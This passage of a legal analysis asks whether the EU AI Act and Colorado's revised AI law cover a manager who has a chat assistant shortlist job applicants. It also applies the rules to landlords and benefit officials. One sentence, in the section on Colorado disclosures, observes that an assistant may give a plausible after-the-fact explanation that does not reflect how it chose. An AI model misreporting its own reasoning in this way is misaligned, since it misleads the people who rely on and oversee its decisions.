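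### Is a landlord with one flat a professional?

Article 3(4) makes an exception for personal use, and Article 2(10) similarly frees natural persons from deployers' obligations when their activity is "purely" personal and non-professional. The European Commission takes this to mean that the person must be acting in a capacity that is both personal and non-professional. An activity is professional if someone gains "an economic benefit on a regular basis" from it, or is otherwise engaged in a business, trade, occupation or freelance work.

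A landlord with one flat receives rent every month, which looks like a regular economic benefit, so under the Commission's test the landlord acts professionally when choosing a tenant and is a deployer. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, expects the exception for non-professional use to be read narrowly, which supports this conclusion.

Choosing a tenant seems to be part of letting a property, because landlords choose tenants in order to collect rent, and the Commission's test applies to the activity that produces the income. Even someone who takes in a lodger, where the choice of a housemate is plainly personal, would probably fail the second half of the test because the rent is a regular benefit. There is still a reasonable argument for the opposite view. Few people would call someone who lets out an inherited flat a professional, and such a landlord may choose a tenant only once every few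 years. One could therefore treat choosing tenants as a separate activity that is too rare to bring a regular benefit.

A job-seeker who pastes her own CV into an assistant is almost certainly exempt. She earns nothing from the search itself, although it relates to an occupation, and the Commission's examples of personal use include students who have AI write their homework. A freelancer who asks an assistant which contracts to bid for is probably a deployer, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines list freelancers as professional users.

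The Commission seems to have considered limiting the exception for deepfakes based on their possible effects on others. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, a commentary on the draft of the 2026 guidelines, reports that people would have lost the exception for publicly available deepfakes that can affect matters of public interest. The final guidelines do not repeat this limit where they explain the exception, and their examples of exempt use include deepfakes that individuals spread on social media.

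The exception for personal, non-professional use seems to depend on the user's role, not on what is at stake for other people. Parents who ask an assistant which of five applicants to hire as a nanny are making an employment decision, but they gain no regular income from it and are not running a business, so they are probably exempt. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they would not lose the exception by breaking data protection law in the process, but they would lose it by committing a crime. The exception covers only the user, so the assistant's provider still has its own duties under the Act.

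### What a deployer has to do

Four articles matter most for someone who uses AI to make decisions about people, and three of them apply only to high-risk systems.

| Provision | Systems it applies to | What the deployer must do | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 4 | Any AI system | Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
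| Article 26 | High-risk systems | Follow the instructions, assign human oversight, monitor, keep logs, inform workers and affected people | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
| Article 27 | High-risk systems, but only for certain deployers | Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits |
| Article 86 | Most high-risk systems listed in Annex III | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to an affected person | 2 August 2026 on paper |

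Article 4 used to require deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, which requires effort but not a result.

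The AI literacy duty in Article 4 extends to chat assistants, and a firm has to consider the people on whom its staff will use AI. One obvious way to comply would be to train managers on what can go wrong when they paste CVs into an assistant. However, Article 4 is about people who use AI on the deployer's behalf. A firm could argue that an unapproved use was not on its behalf and that it therefore owed no training for it, even though training would have helped most there.

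The other rules that apply regardless of the high-risk label give the nine rejected applicants little protection. Article 5 bans certain practices for every deployer, but it does not ban asking for the best three of twelve CVs. Article 50 requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, some published texts, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The provider must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, but the applicants never talk to it, and in the Commission's view that duty does not cover people who only receive AI output through another person.

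### How much depends on the high-risk label

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. Whether a manager's prompt can turn a general assistant into such a system depends on the assistant's intended purpose and on Article 25. The European Commission has so far published only draft guidance on classification (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). If a prompt can have this effect, and the firm is the deployer, the applicants' position would be very different.

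The firm would have to arrange human oversight and tell all twelve applicants that it was using a high-risk system to help decide about them. A discriminatory shortlist might count as a serious incident, because the amended Act's definition includes malfunctions that lead to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The firm would then have to report it immediately.

The duty to inform workers and their representatives beforehand matters more for promotions and dismissals than for outside applicants. EU countries may also pass laws that protect workers better than the Act does.

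Under Article 86, a rejected applicant could ask the firm what role the assistant played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the firm based its decision on the system's output, and if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A manager who interviews only the assistant's three picks would struggle to deny rejecting the rest based on its output. But an applicant who doesn't know the manager used AI has no reason to ask, so in practice the right to an explanation depends on the notice under Article 26.

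As an ordinary employer, the firm would not have to carry out an impact assessment under Article 27. That duty applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

These duties fit badly if the manager is the deployer instead. The manager has no staff to train, and only deployers who are employers have to inform workers' representatives. Keeping logs would be easier, since the conversation is in the manager's own account. But applicants would depend on the manager for their notice and explanation, and the manager may have good reason to hide the assistant's use from the firm. This is another argument for treating the firm as the deployer, since the Act's protections would otherwise be weakest when an employee acts in secret.

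The high-risk label would matter even more for the official handling a benefit claim. Annex III includes systems intended for public authorities to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The authority would have to complete an impact assessment before first using the system and send the results to the regulator. It would also have to check that the system was in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and could not use it otherwise. If an official's question made a general assistant high-risk, this rule would effectively ban its use unless the provider had registered it for that purpose.

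Deployer status imposes almost no obligations on the landlord. Annex III does not list choosing tenants, but it does list systems intended to evaluate creditworthiness, which could matter if the landlord asks whether an applicant can afford the rent. A landlord without employees or helpers also has nobody to train under Article 4.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU split the AI amendments from a wider package and sped up their adoption so that new deadlines would take effect before that date. They took effect on 27 July. According to A&O Shearman, the Commission had wanted to make the delay depend on readiness, but the final text sets fixed dates, including 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

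The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 26 and 27, but not the part that contains Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Probably no one can use it yet, because it requires a high-risk system and the EU also postponed the classification rules in Article 6. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists, but the more natural reading is that no hiring system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

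Under Article 111, if a high-risk system is already on the market when the new rules start, the Act generally applies to its provider and deployers only once the system's design changes significantly. An employer using an old CV-screening product that its vendor rarely updates could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Someone using a general assistant is less likely to benefit, because providers keep replacing the underlying models, and a new model would probably count as a significant change or a new system. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

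## Does a general assistant become high-risk when it is asked to rank applicants?

The AI Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends for it, so a manager's request to rank applicants does not by itself make a general assistant high-risk. But the assistant may already be high-risk. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission considers that a provider intends a system for uses such as hiring if it offers the system for almost any task and does not consistently rule those uses out.

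The case is harder when the provider has properly ruled out using the assistant for hiring. A manager who uses it to rank applicants anyway has either almost no duties under the Act or the duties of a provider, depending on how one reads Article 25.

### The uses listed in Annex III

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. Article 6(1) covers regulated products and their safety components, so it isn't relevant to ranking job applicants. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III. The annex groups these uses into eight broad areas, including employment and essential services. The list is exhaustive, and a system must match a specific use within an area.

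Choosing job applicants is on the list of high-risk uses, under point 4(a). In a European Commission example close to what the manager does, a tool compares CVs with a job description and produces a ranking such as "top 5 candidates". Recruiters are free to override the ranking, but the Commission still considers the tool high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. An evaluation counts if it "appreciably influences" the process, even if it doesn't settle who gets the job.

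Point 4(b) covers decisions about existing workers, including promotion and dismissal. The Commission includes decisions that a human formally makes while relying significantly on the system's output. The raises and layoffs that managers described to pollsters could therefore fall under point 4(b).

For the landlord and the official, the classification depends more on the exact task. Point 5(b) covers the evaluation of people's creditworthiness. The European Commission explains this as their ability and willingness to meet payment obligations, and specifically mentions credit scores that determine access to housing. A system intended to estimate whether prospective tenants will pay the rent would therefore be high-risk, but one intended to predict whether they will be quiet neighbours would not.

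For public benefits, which come under point 5(a), the Commission treats a case handler's chatbot as high-risk if it answers legal questions about a particular person's application, even though the case handler makes the decision. A chatbot that only supplies facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, can be exempt if the case handler has to review the information. An official who pastes in a claim and asks whether the claimant qualifies is asking for a legal assessment, so the exemption would not apply.

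The job-seeker's use is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Commission gives the example of a system that helps candidates adapt their CVs to a vacancy, and explains that the candidate starts and manages this use outside the employer's control.

### Whose purpose counts?

The entries for hiring, credit and benefits all contain the words "intended to be used". The European Commission equates this with the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines under Article 3(12). If that purpose includes none of the listed uses, the system cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2). The provider has to work this out before putting the system on the market, and a system can be high-risk even if nobody ever uses it.

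Suppose two companies build assistants on the same model. One advertises its assistant for shortlisting job applicants, and the other sells its assistant as a translation tool. A manager pastes the same twelve CVs and prompt into each and gets the same three names. Only the first assistant is high-risk, because its maker advertises it for shortlisting, even though the effect on the nine rejected applicants is the same.

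Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, and the Commission states explicitly that the circumstances in which a judge uses a system do not determine its classification. If a judge in the EU asked ChatGPT what Judge Padilla asked it in Colombia, the question alone would not make ChatGPT high-risk.

In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper instead says that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines the intended purpose "in the regulatory sense", because the user decides on the specific use. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. That view works only if the user has already become a provider, which depends on Article 25.

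### The purpose of an assistant for everything

CV-screening software has an obvious purpose, whereas the provider of a general assistant may describe it as help with any kind of work. In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission considers everything the provider has written about such a system, including contracts, terms of service, usage policy and advertising. If these materials offer the system for a "generality of contexts and functions" without consistently ruling out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

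Any current assistant can rank twelve CVs, and after several widely reported polls, every provider has reason to expect that managers will ask for this.

In the Commission's view, a provider can't keep a system out of the high-risk category by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples or its positioning of the product promote that use. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. For example, a usage policy that forbids hiring decisions would carry little weight if a video on the provider's website showed a recruiter comparing candidates with the assistant. DLA Piper observes that many providers mention HR and recruitment in their marketing, and thinks the Commission's standard may be hard for them to meet.

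Whether the assistant refuses to rank applicants may also affect its classification. In its chapter on elections, the European Commission accepts that a general-purpose system is not high-risk if it has sufficient safeguards, such as a clear reply from a chatbot that it cannot give voting advice. By analogy, an assistant's refusal to rank applicants would be good evidence that its provider did not intend it for hiring. The analogy is imperfect because the elections entry covers only systems aimed at influencing voters, not those that merely could, whereas ranking applicants is itself the listed use, whatever else the assistant is for.

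It is doubtful that a court would uphold paragraph 12 as drafted. The Commission's draft says that high-risk uses "will be deemed" part of the purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) reports that they "may potentially be deemed" part of it, and this softer version may turn out to be the better prediction. Article 3(12) refers to a use that the provider has specified, and a provider who never mentions hiring has arguably not specified that use. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission accepts that a system for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because it could in theory be used to select a self-employed bidder. Paragraph 12 could also make most popular assistants high-risk for hiring, credit, benefits and exam marking all at once, although the Commission describes the high-risk category as limited and proportionate.

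On the other hand, a provider who advertises an assistant for every task at work is also advertising it for hiring. If providers could avoid the high-risk duties by describing their products vaguely, a company that honestly labelled its product as a recruitment tool would have all the duties, while a competitor selling the same capability as a general assistant would have none. This argument is convincing where the marketing mentions office work or HR, but weaker where the provider describes the assistant only as something to chat with.

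The burden on providers may also be smaller than it looks. For systems that produce credit scores but also have other purposes, the Commission would limit the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose. If it took the same approach to general assistants, a provider would have to show that its assistant met the required standards for choosing applicants, but not for other uses such as writing poems.

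The Commission may still change the draft, including paragraph 12. It published the draft on 19 May 2026 and, according to DLA Piper, closed the consultation on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission had apparently not adopted one by early December.

### The exemptions, and why profiling removes them

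A system with a listed purpose can still avoid the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if its role in decisions is minor enough. The provider has to show that it intends the system for at least one of four limited tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents into a standard format;
- improving the result of something a human has already completed, such as the wording of a finished promotion report;
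- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching documents.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. It treats scoring or ranking as more than a procedural task, and a recommendation about a particular case as more than preparation. A request for the best three of twelve CVs involves both a ranking and a recommendation.

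Asking the assistant for a second opinion would not obviously be safer. If the manager ranks the applicants first and the assistant then proposes a substantially different order, the Commission would not regard this as improving completed work, because "improve" does not cover a materially different result. Correcting the spelling in the rejection letters would count as improvement. A tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if it only turns a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications into an advertisement, but it is high-risk if it devises the qualifications itself or goes on to judge CVs against the description it wrote.

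None of the four conditions can exempt a system that profiles people. Article 6(3) uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the Commission breaks down into three elements: automated processing, the use of personal data, and the aim of evaluating something personal about someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. An assistant that ranks applicants meets all three, since it processes their CVs to judge how well they would do the job. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement.

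The manager's request for a ranking is enough to determine the result, and profiling only confirms it. Profiling matters more when the manager asks for something less than a ranking. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits official, provided the official still reviews the relevant information in them. A plain summary of each CV looks similar. But if the manager asks for each applicant's strengths and likely weaknesses, the assistant is profiling applicants by evaluating them, and the exemption is no longer available.

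In the European Commission's view, the manager making the final choice has no effect on whether a listed use applies, because human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Human involvement can support an argument that the system's task is only procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot obtain an exemption simply by requiring a human to check the output.

The exemption also applies to the system as a whole, not to individual conversations. The provider has to claim it, document the reasons and register the system in the EU database before release. If ranking applicants is one of an assistant's intended purposes, the assistant does not become exempt when a manager uses it only to put CVs in a table.

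### When does a user become the provider?

If the provider has clearly and consistently excluded hiring, so that the assistant is not high-risk, Article 25(1)(c) may still apply. According to the European Commission's summary, deployers and others may take on the provider's duties if they modify the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk. They can do this without altering the software, because Article 25(1)(b) deals separately with substantial modifications.

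The rule about changing an assistant's purpose does not apply if the assistant was high-risk from the start. If hiring was already one of its purposes, using it to rank applicants does not change its purpose.

The Commission has not yet explained what counts as modifying a system's purpose, and is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. People can use an assistant on job applications in ways that range from asking a single question to building something close to a product.

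A single prompt is the weakest case for saying that the assistant's purpose has changed. When the manager types "pick the best three", the assistant itself does not change. Other users get the same system with the same documentation, and the manager's next question may be about holiday dates. It is a stretch to say that using the assistant for a new purpose in this way gives the assistant itself a new purpose.

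A saved prompt is harder to classify. The manager might save a prompt that tells the assistant to score each CV from 1 to 10 on five criteria, and paste it in for every vacancy. This is more systematic, but it is still one person's way of using a tool. The case changes if the firm sends the prompt to all its managers with a note on how to use it, because the firm has then stated in writing what the assistant is for, much as a provider does in its instructions for use. A staff policy telling managers to shortlist applicants with the company's assistant could have the same effect, even without a saved prompt.

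A general assistant most plausibly becomes high-risk when a customer builds a custom version of it. Several chat services let customers give such a version its own name, standing instructions and reference files. If an HR officer builds a "CV Ranker", adds the firm's selection criteria and shares it with the managers, the firm has given it a purpose listed in Annex III. The European Commission's remarks about combining AI systems support this view, because the Commission treats components configured for a listed use as a single high-risk system. The firm might even be a provider without Article 25, because the Act's ordinary definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use.

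Whether a general assistant becomes high-risk seems to depend on whether someone has set it up for hiring in a lasting way or has only asked it a question. The amount of technical work is a poor guide, since a custom assistant may take ten minutes to build.

### Almost no duties, or a manufacturer's duties

The same prompt and the same twelve CVs can lead to three very different results.

| Situation | Is the assistant high-risk? | Who has the provider's duties? | What does the firm have to do, if it is the deployer? |
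| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The provider did not consistently exclude hiring | Yes, from the start | The assistant's maker | Carry out a high-risk deployer's duties |
| The provider excluded hiring, and the prompt is only misuse | No | Nobody | Support its staff's AI literacy |
| The provider excluded hiring, and the prompt changes the purpose | Yes, because of the prompt | The firm | Carry out a manufacturer's duties |

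Oddly, a provider that clearly bans the use of its assistant in hiring is exempt from the high-risk rules, while a firm that still uses it to rank applicants has either far fewer duties than an ordinary high-risk deployer or far more.

The 40-person firm would find it nearly impossible to meet a provider's duties. Before the manager asked for the best three applicants, the firm would need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment. The Act lets providers of hiring systems do this assessment themselves, but the firm knows almost nothing about how another company trained and tested its model. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to help a new provider with information and technical access. This obligation lapses if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, in which case the firm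 would have no right to that help.

There is still a serious case for treating the firm as a provider. Article 25(1)(c) specifically includes general-purpose systems, and the most obvious way for a deployer to change the purpose of such a system is to put it to a new use. DLA Piper concludes that the regulatory burden falls on whoever determines and directs the high-risk use. Treating the prompt as mere misuse would also leave an employer who ignores the provider's ban with fewer duties than one who buys a proper screening product, and the nine rejected applicants would lose the protection that the Act provides for this kind of selection.

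The arguments for treating the prompt as misuse are stronger. Article 3(13) uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for certain uses outside a system's intended purpose. If every such use changed the intended purpose, anyone who misused an ordinary system for a listed purpose would become a provider, and the concept of misuse would cover almost nothing in those areas. A provider must also assess its system before putting it into service, which the manager could not do if the same prompt both created the high-risk system and put it into use.

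The Act also suggests that people can use a general assistant for a high-risk purpose and remain deployers. As adopted in 2024, Article 75 provides for checks on general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. That wording would be strange if people became providers when they first used the system for such a purpose.

Article 25(1)(c) still has a purpose, because it can apply to custom assistants and to firms that formally adopt a general assistant for hiring. This does leave a gap in protection for applicants, but if the Commission keeps paragraph 12, few providers will find it easy to exclude hiring.

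### Can foreseeable misuse bind the provider?

If the manager is misusing the assistant, the Act offers only limited support for holding its provider responsible, even though the misuse was easy to foresee. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as part of their risk management, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Foreseeable misuse cannot make an ordinary system high-risk, because misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

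Managers' use of an assistant for hiring might still matter indirectly when the provider has ruled it out. Suppose the provider also offers the assistant to schools for grading exams, which is another use listed in Annex III. The assistant is then high-risk because of the exams, and the provider arguably has to consider what happens when managers ignore the ban on hiring.

Paragraph 12 of the draft is a more direct route, because there the European Commission uses foreseeability to help establish what the provider intended. This seems to conflict with paragraph 10, where the Commission distinguishes intended use from foreseeable misuse. The two paragraphs are consistent if managers' foreseeable use of an assistant for hiring counts as part of its intended purpose unless the provider has consistently ruled that use out, in which case it is misuse.

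### The verdict on the manager

If the Commission keeps paragraph 12, the chat assistant the manager uses will probably count as high-risk from December 2027, unless its provider has consistently excluded its use in hiring. It will be high-risk before the manager types anything. The firm, as the likely deployer, will have the duties of a deployer of a high-risk system, and the assistant's maker will have those of a provider. Asking for the best three of twelve CVs will not make the manager or the firm a provider.

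If the provider has excluded hiring in both its policy and its marketing, the better view is that the manager has misused a system that is not high-risk. The firm then has almost no duties under the Act, and the Act's high-risk rules do not protect the applicants. The firm risks taking on a manufacturer's duties only if it turns the assistant into a standing hiring tool, for example by building a custom version for its managers.

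Providers may well dispute that their assistants are high-risk. National authorities can evaluate a system's classification, order the provider to comply, and penalize a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Until an authority acts, a firm could formally have the duties of a high-risk deployer for an assistant that the provider does not treat as high-risk.

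## Does Colorado's law cover a manager who asks a chatbot?

Whether Colorado's law applies depends on how someone uses a tool, whatever its maker intended. If a manager interviews only the three applicants a chat assistant picked, the firm would count as a deployer unless an exclusion aimed at chatbots applies. Law firms mostly assume that this exclusion covers general assistants as long as their makers forbid such uses. But the exclusion also depends on what "a person" intends, so the manager's intent may count too.

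### The second attempt at a law

Colorado passed its first AI Act, SB 24-205, in 2024. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, calls it the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A state work group proposed a replacement, and legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026. The House passed the bill by 57 to 6, and, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate cast its last vote on 12 May, by 34 to 1.

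The new Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, omits the old Act's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* points out. The remaining duties are mostly to tell people that a tool played a part in a decision and to let them challenge the result.

### Following the definitions

Whether the firm has any duties depends on linked definitions in the Act. ADMT is technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. It becomes covered ADMT when someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision in a covered domain, such as employment or housing. A deployer is anyone doing business in Colorado who deploys covered ADMT.

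Exclusions aside, the manager's use meets each part of the law's definitions. The CVs contain personal data, the assistant recommends three people, and choosing whom to interview is part of selecting someone for a job. Nobody needs to have bought, installed or configured anything. The Act does not define "deploy", but the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a draft from August 2026, would define it as using a covered ADMT in a way that materially influences a consequential decision. Under that definition, a manager who types a question and acts on the answer would be deploying the assistant.

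Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that Colorado's law has no minimum size for deployers and also covers nonprofits. The Act protects "consumers", who include employees, job applicants who live in Colorado, and anyone whom a business operating there evaluates for an opportunity in the state.

The Act has no counterpart to the EU's phrase "under its authority", so unapproved use has to be analysed a little differently. The firm does business in Colorado, and the manager, as an employee, normally doesn't do so in their own right. That makes the firm the natural deployer even if it never authorised the assistant. The firm could argue that it deployed nothing because nobody responsible for choosing its software chose the assistant, but a court would probably be reluctant to accept this, since it would leave the applicants with no deployer. The Department has asked for views on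 how to divide the duties when a vendor or staffing agency runs the tool, but not on employees who act alone.

Colorado's law expressly covers residential leases, so the result for the landlord with one flat differs from the result under the EU's AI Act. Renting out a flat is probably "doing business" in the state, though Colorado's law does not define the phrase. The law also covers public benefits, but whether the official's agency is "doing business" is open to dispute. The draft rules use a cut to someone's energy subsidy to illustrate the duty to explain, which suggests that the Department expects at least some benefit providers to comply. The job-seeker does not make a consequential decision, because they decide nothing about anyone else.

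### What the nine rejected applicants would get

If the firm is a deployer, it can give applicants the required advance notice publicly, for example through a prominent link beside the job advertisement. Unless the firm keeps a standing notice, a manager who thinks of asking the assistant only after the CVs arrive may have missed the easiest time to notify applicants.

Each of the nine then has an "adverse outcome", so the firm must make a second disclosure within thirty days. It must describe the decision and the assistant's role in plain language, and explain the applicant's rights and how to get more information, including the assistant's name, version and developer and the sources of the personal data. The August draft would also require the principal reasons for the rejection. Citing the firm's internal standards would not be enough, and if the reasons included a score or an inference,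 the firm would have to disclose it and identify the data behind it.

This is awkward for a manager who asked only for "the best three". The assistant may not have explained why it left out the other nine, and if the manager asks afterwards, it may give a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it chose.

An applicant can have wrong facts corrected on request, but not opinions, predictions or scores. This would cover job dates that the assistant misread, but probably not a judgement such as "weak communicator". The applicant can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. It probably would be for a small firm with nine rejected CVs, because someone with the authority to change the outcome could read them in an afternoon. But the Act also requires that reviewer to have training and to know the principal factors behind the assistant's output.

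According to *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen, the records the manager's firm has to keep probably include the tool's inputs and outputs. In this case, both are in the manager's personal account.

### The exclusion for chatbots

The Act removes certain tools from the definition of ADMT altogether. A tool on that list can never be a covered ADMT, so nobody can be its deployer and none of the duties above arise. Calculators, spam filters and spell-checkers are on it. So is technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content, but only if it meets two conditions:

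1. The technology is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision.
2. It is subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its content in a consequential decision.

CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, reads the first condition to mean that the exclusion is lost if any one of the five verbs applies. On that reading, a contract to supply an assistant for recruitment would be enough to lose it, as would an advertisement showing a recruiter comparing candidates. A custom assistant such as the HR officer's "CV Ranker" would count as "configured". A saved prompt with scoring criteria is less clear, since it sets up the manager's request more than it sets up the assistant.

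The second condition requires the policy to prohibit such uses. A policy that allowed them as long as a human checked the result would not meet it, and the assistant would then be ADMT regardless of anyone's intent. CCIA asked the Attorney General to confirm that a general ban in the terms of service is enough and that the maker does not have to monitor what users do.

The 2024 Act also excluded a conversational tool if its policy banned discriminatory or harmful content, unless the tool, once deployed, made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. The manager's use alone would therefore have brought the assistant under that version of the law. In 2026, legislators removed this exception and added the conditions about intention and prohibited use, which leaves at least three ways to read the exclusion.

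Law firms read the Act as excluding all properly governed assistants. ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to fall outside it if they are "properly configured and governed", and advises makers to state in marketing and contracts that their chatbots are not intended for consequential decisions. The National Law Review similarly treats general-purpose language models as excluded if nobody has specifically configured or marketed them for such decisions and their policies forbid that use. On this reading, the maker's conduct determines whether the Act covers an assistant, and a manager who ignores the policy has no duties under it.

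Legislators removed the words that would have made the user's conduct decisive, which gives this reading some support. The reading also gives the second condition a clear purpose, because requiring a policy would seem to have little point if breaking it cancelled the exclusion.

**The manager's own intention brings the assistant back under the law.** The exclusion refers to what "a person" intends. Where the same Act limits a developer's liability, it uses a nearly identical list of verbs but ends it with "by the developer". The exclusion's drafters could have added that phrase but didn't. The verbs also don't apply only to developers, since customers configure tools and sign contracts too. CCIA evidently sees the risk, since it asked for a rule that a deployer's intention cannot defeat the developer's exclusion unless the developer shared that intention.

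The main objection is that the exclusion would then almost never apply. The law covers a tool only when someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision, and people who do that usually intend to. But the exclusion could still apply in some cases. Suppose a letting agency's website chatbot, meant to answer questions about viewing times, wrongly tells a visitor that he doesn't qualify for a flat. The agency never intended the chatbot to decide anything, so the exclusion could protect the agency if the other conditions hold. That use is narrow, but it fits the exclusion's opening words about technology that communicates with consumers.

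This reading would not especially burden the makers of assistants either. As explained below, other parts of the Act already relieve them of most duties and liability when a customer uses a tool in a way the makers did not intend.

**Only tools that talk to consumers are excluded.** A manager choosing staff doesn't look much like a consumer, but the exclusion may still apply, because the Act counts employees as consumers and the exclusion describes the technology rather than a particular chat. A free assistant that millions of people use at home plainly communicates with consumers. The argument that the exclusion doesn't apply is stronger for an edition sold only to businesses, but it would make a manager with an approved company account more likely to fall under the Act than one who secretly uses a personal account.

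The second reading fits the words best, although a judge who wanted the exclusion to have more effect could reasonably choose the first. The Attorney General could settle the point by rule, but the definitions in the August draft do not address whose intention counts. Until that is settled, an employer who relies on the exclusion is taking a risk to avoid a notice and a few letters.

### Asking only for summaries

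The manager may be safer using the assistant only to prepare information for human review. The Act also excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for "human review of administrative processing". The last phrase is obscure and may not cover reading job applications. Under a separate, clearer provision, using ADMT to summarise, organise or present information for human review is not a consequential decision, provided the system doesn't produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

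Using a chatbot to put twelve CVs into a table of qualifications and years of experience would probably count as solely a summary. Asking it for each applicant's strengths and weaknesses probably wouldn't, because the Department's August proposals define an "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. A manager who gets the table and then asks who looks best is no longer using the chatbot solely to summarise.

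A neutral request doesn't guarantee a neutral summary, as the differing GPT-4o-mini summaries in *Bias in the Tails* showed. If a summary characterises an applicant when the manager didn't ask for that, whether the exclusion still applies would depend on how much the characterisation affected the manager's choice.

### How much influence is enough?

If the assistant is ADMT, the remaining test is whether its output materially influences the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor ("non-de minimis" in the Act), and it can affect the outcome by, for example, ranking or recommending people. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

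This test is harder to meet than the 2024 Act's. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, the old "substantial factor" test required only that a system assist a decision and be capable of altering it. Now the output must actually make a difference to the decision. California's test is harder still to meet, because its rules exempt tools whose output a human properly reviews.

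It is hard to prove that a chatbot's output made a difference to a manager's decision. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for comment. Under both, an output such as a ranking or recommendation is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the process (or used it to screen what they saw), and it is consistent with the outcome. The firm can then try to show otherwise.

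The standards differ in what counts as trivial and in what the firm must show. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Mattering less than other factors is not enough. The firm could rebut the presumption by showing that the manager recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off to everyone. It could also offer other persuasive evidence of independent judgement.

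Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it was not a substantial factor, and it may fail to be substantial if other information played a significantly larger role. Rebuttal evidence would show that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information, reached a result consistent with it, and had the authority and understanding to decide on that basis. The manager could have done this before or after seeing the assistant's answer.

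The manager with twelve CVs could use the assistant in several ways.

| What the manager does | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews the assistant's three picks without reading the CVs | Material influence | Material influence |
| Writes down a shortlist after reading the CVs, then asks the assistant, which agrees | The firm can rebut the presumption | The firm can rebut the presumption |
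| Asks the assistant first, then reads all twelve CVs and agrees with it | Probably material influence | The firm can probably rebut the presumption |
| Asks the assistant only to correct the rejection letters | No material influence | No material influence |

The choice of standard matters most in the third row. Under Standard 1, the manager's seeing the recommendation before deciding and then following it both count against the firm, but reading the CVs counts in its favour. Under Standard 2, reading the CVs carefully may be enough.

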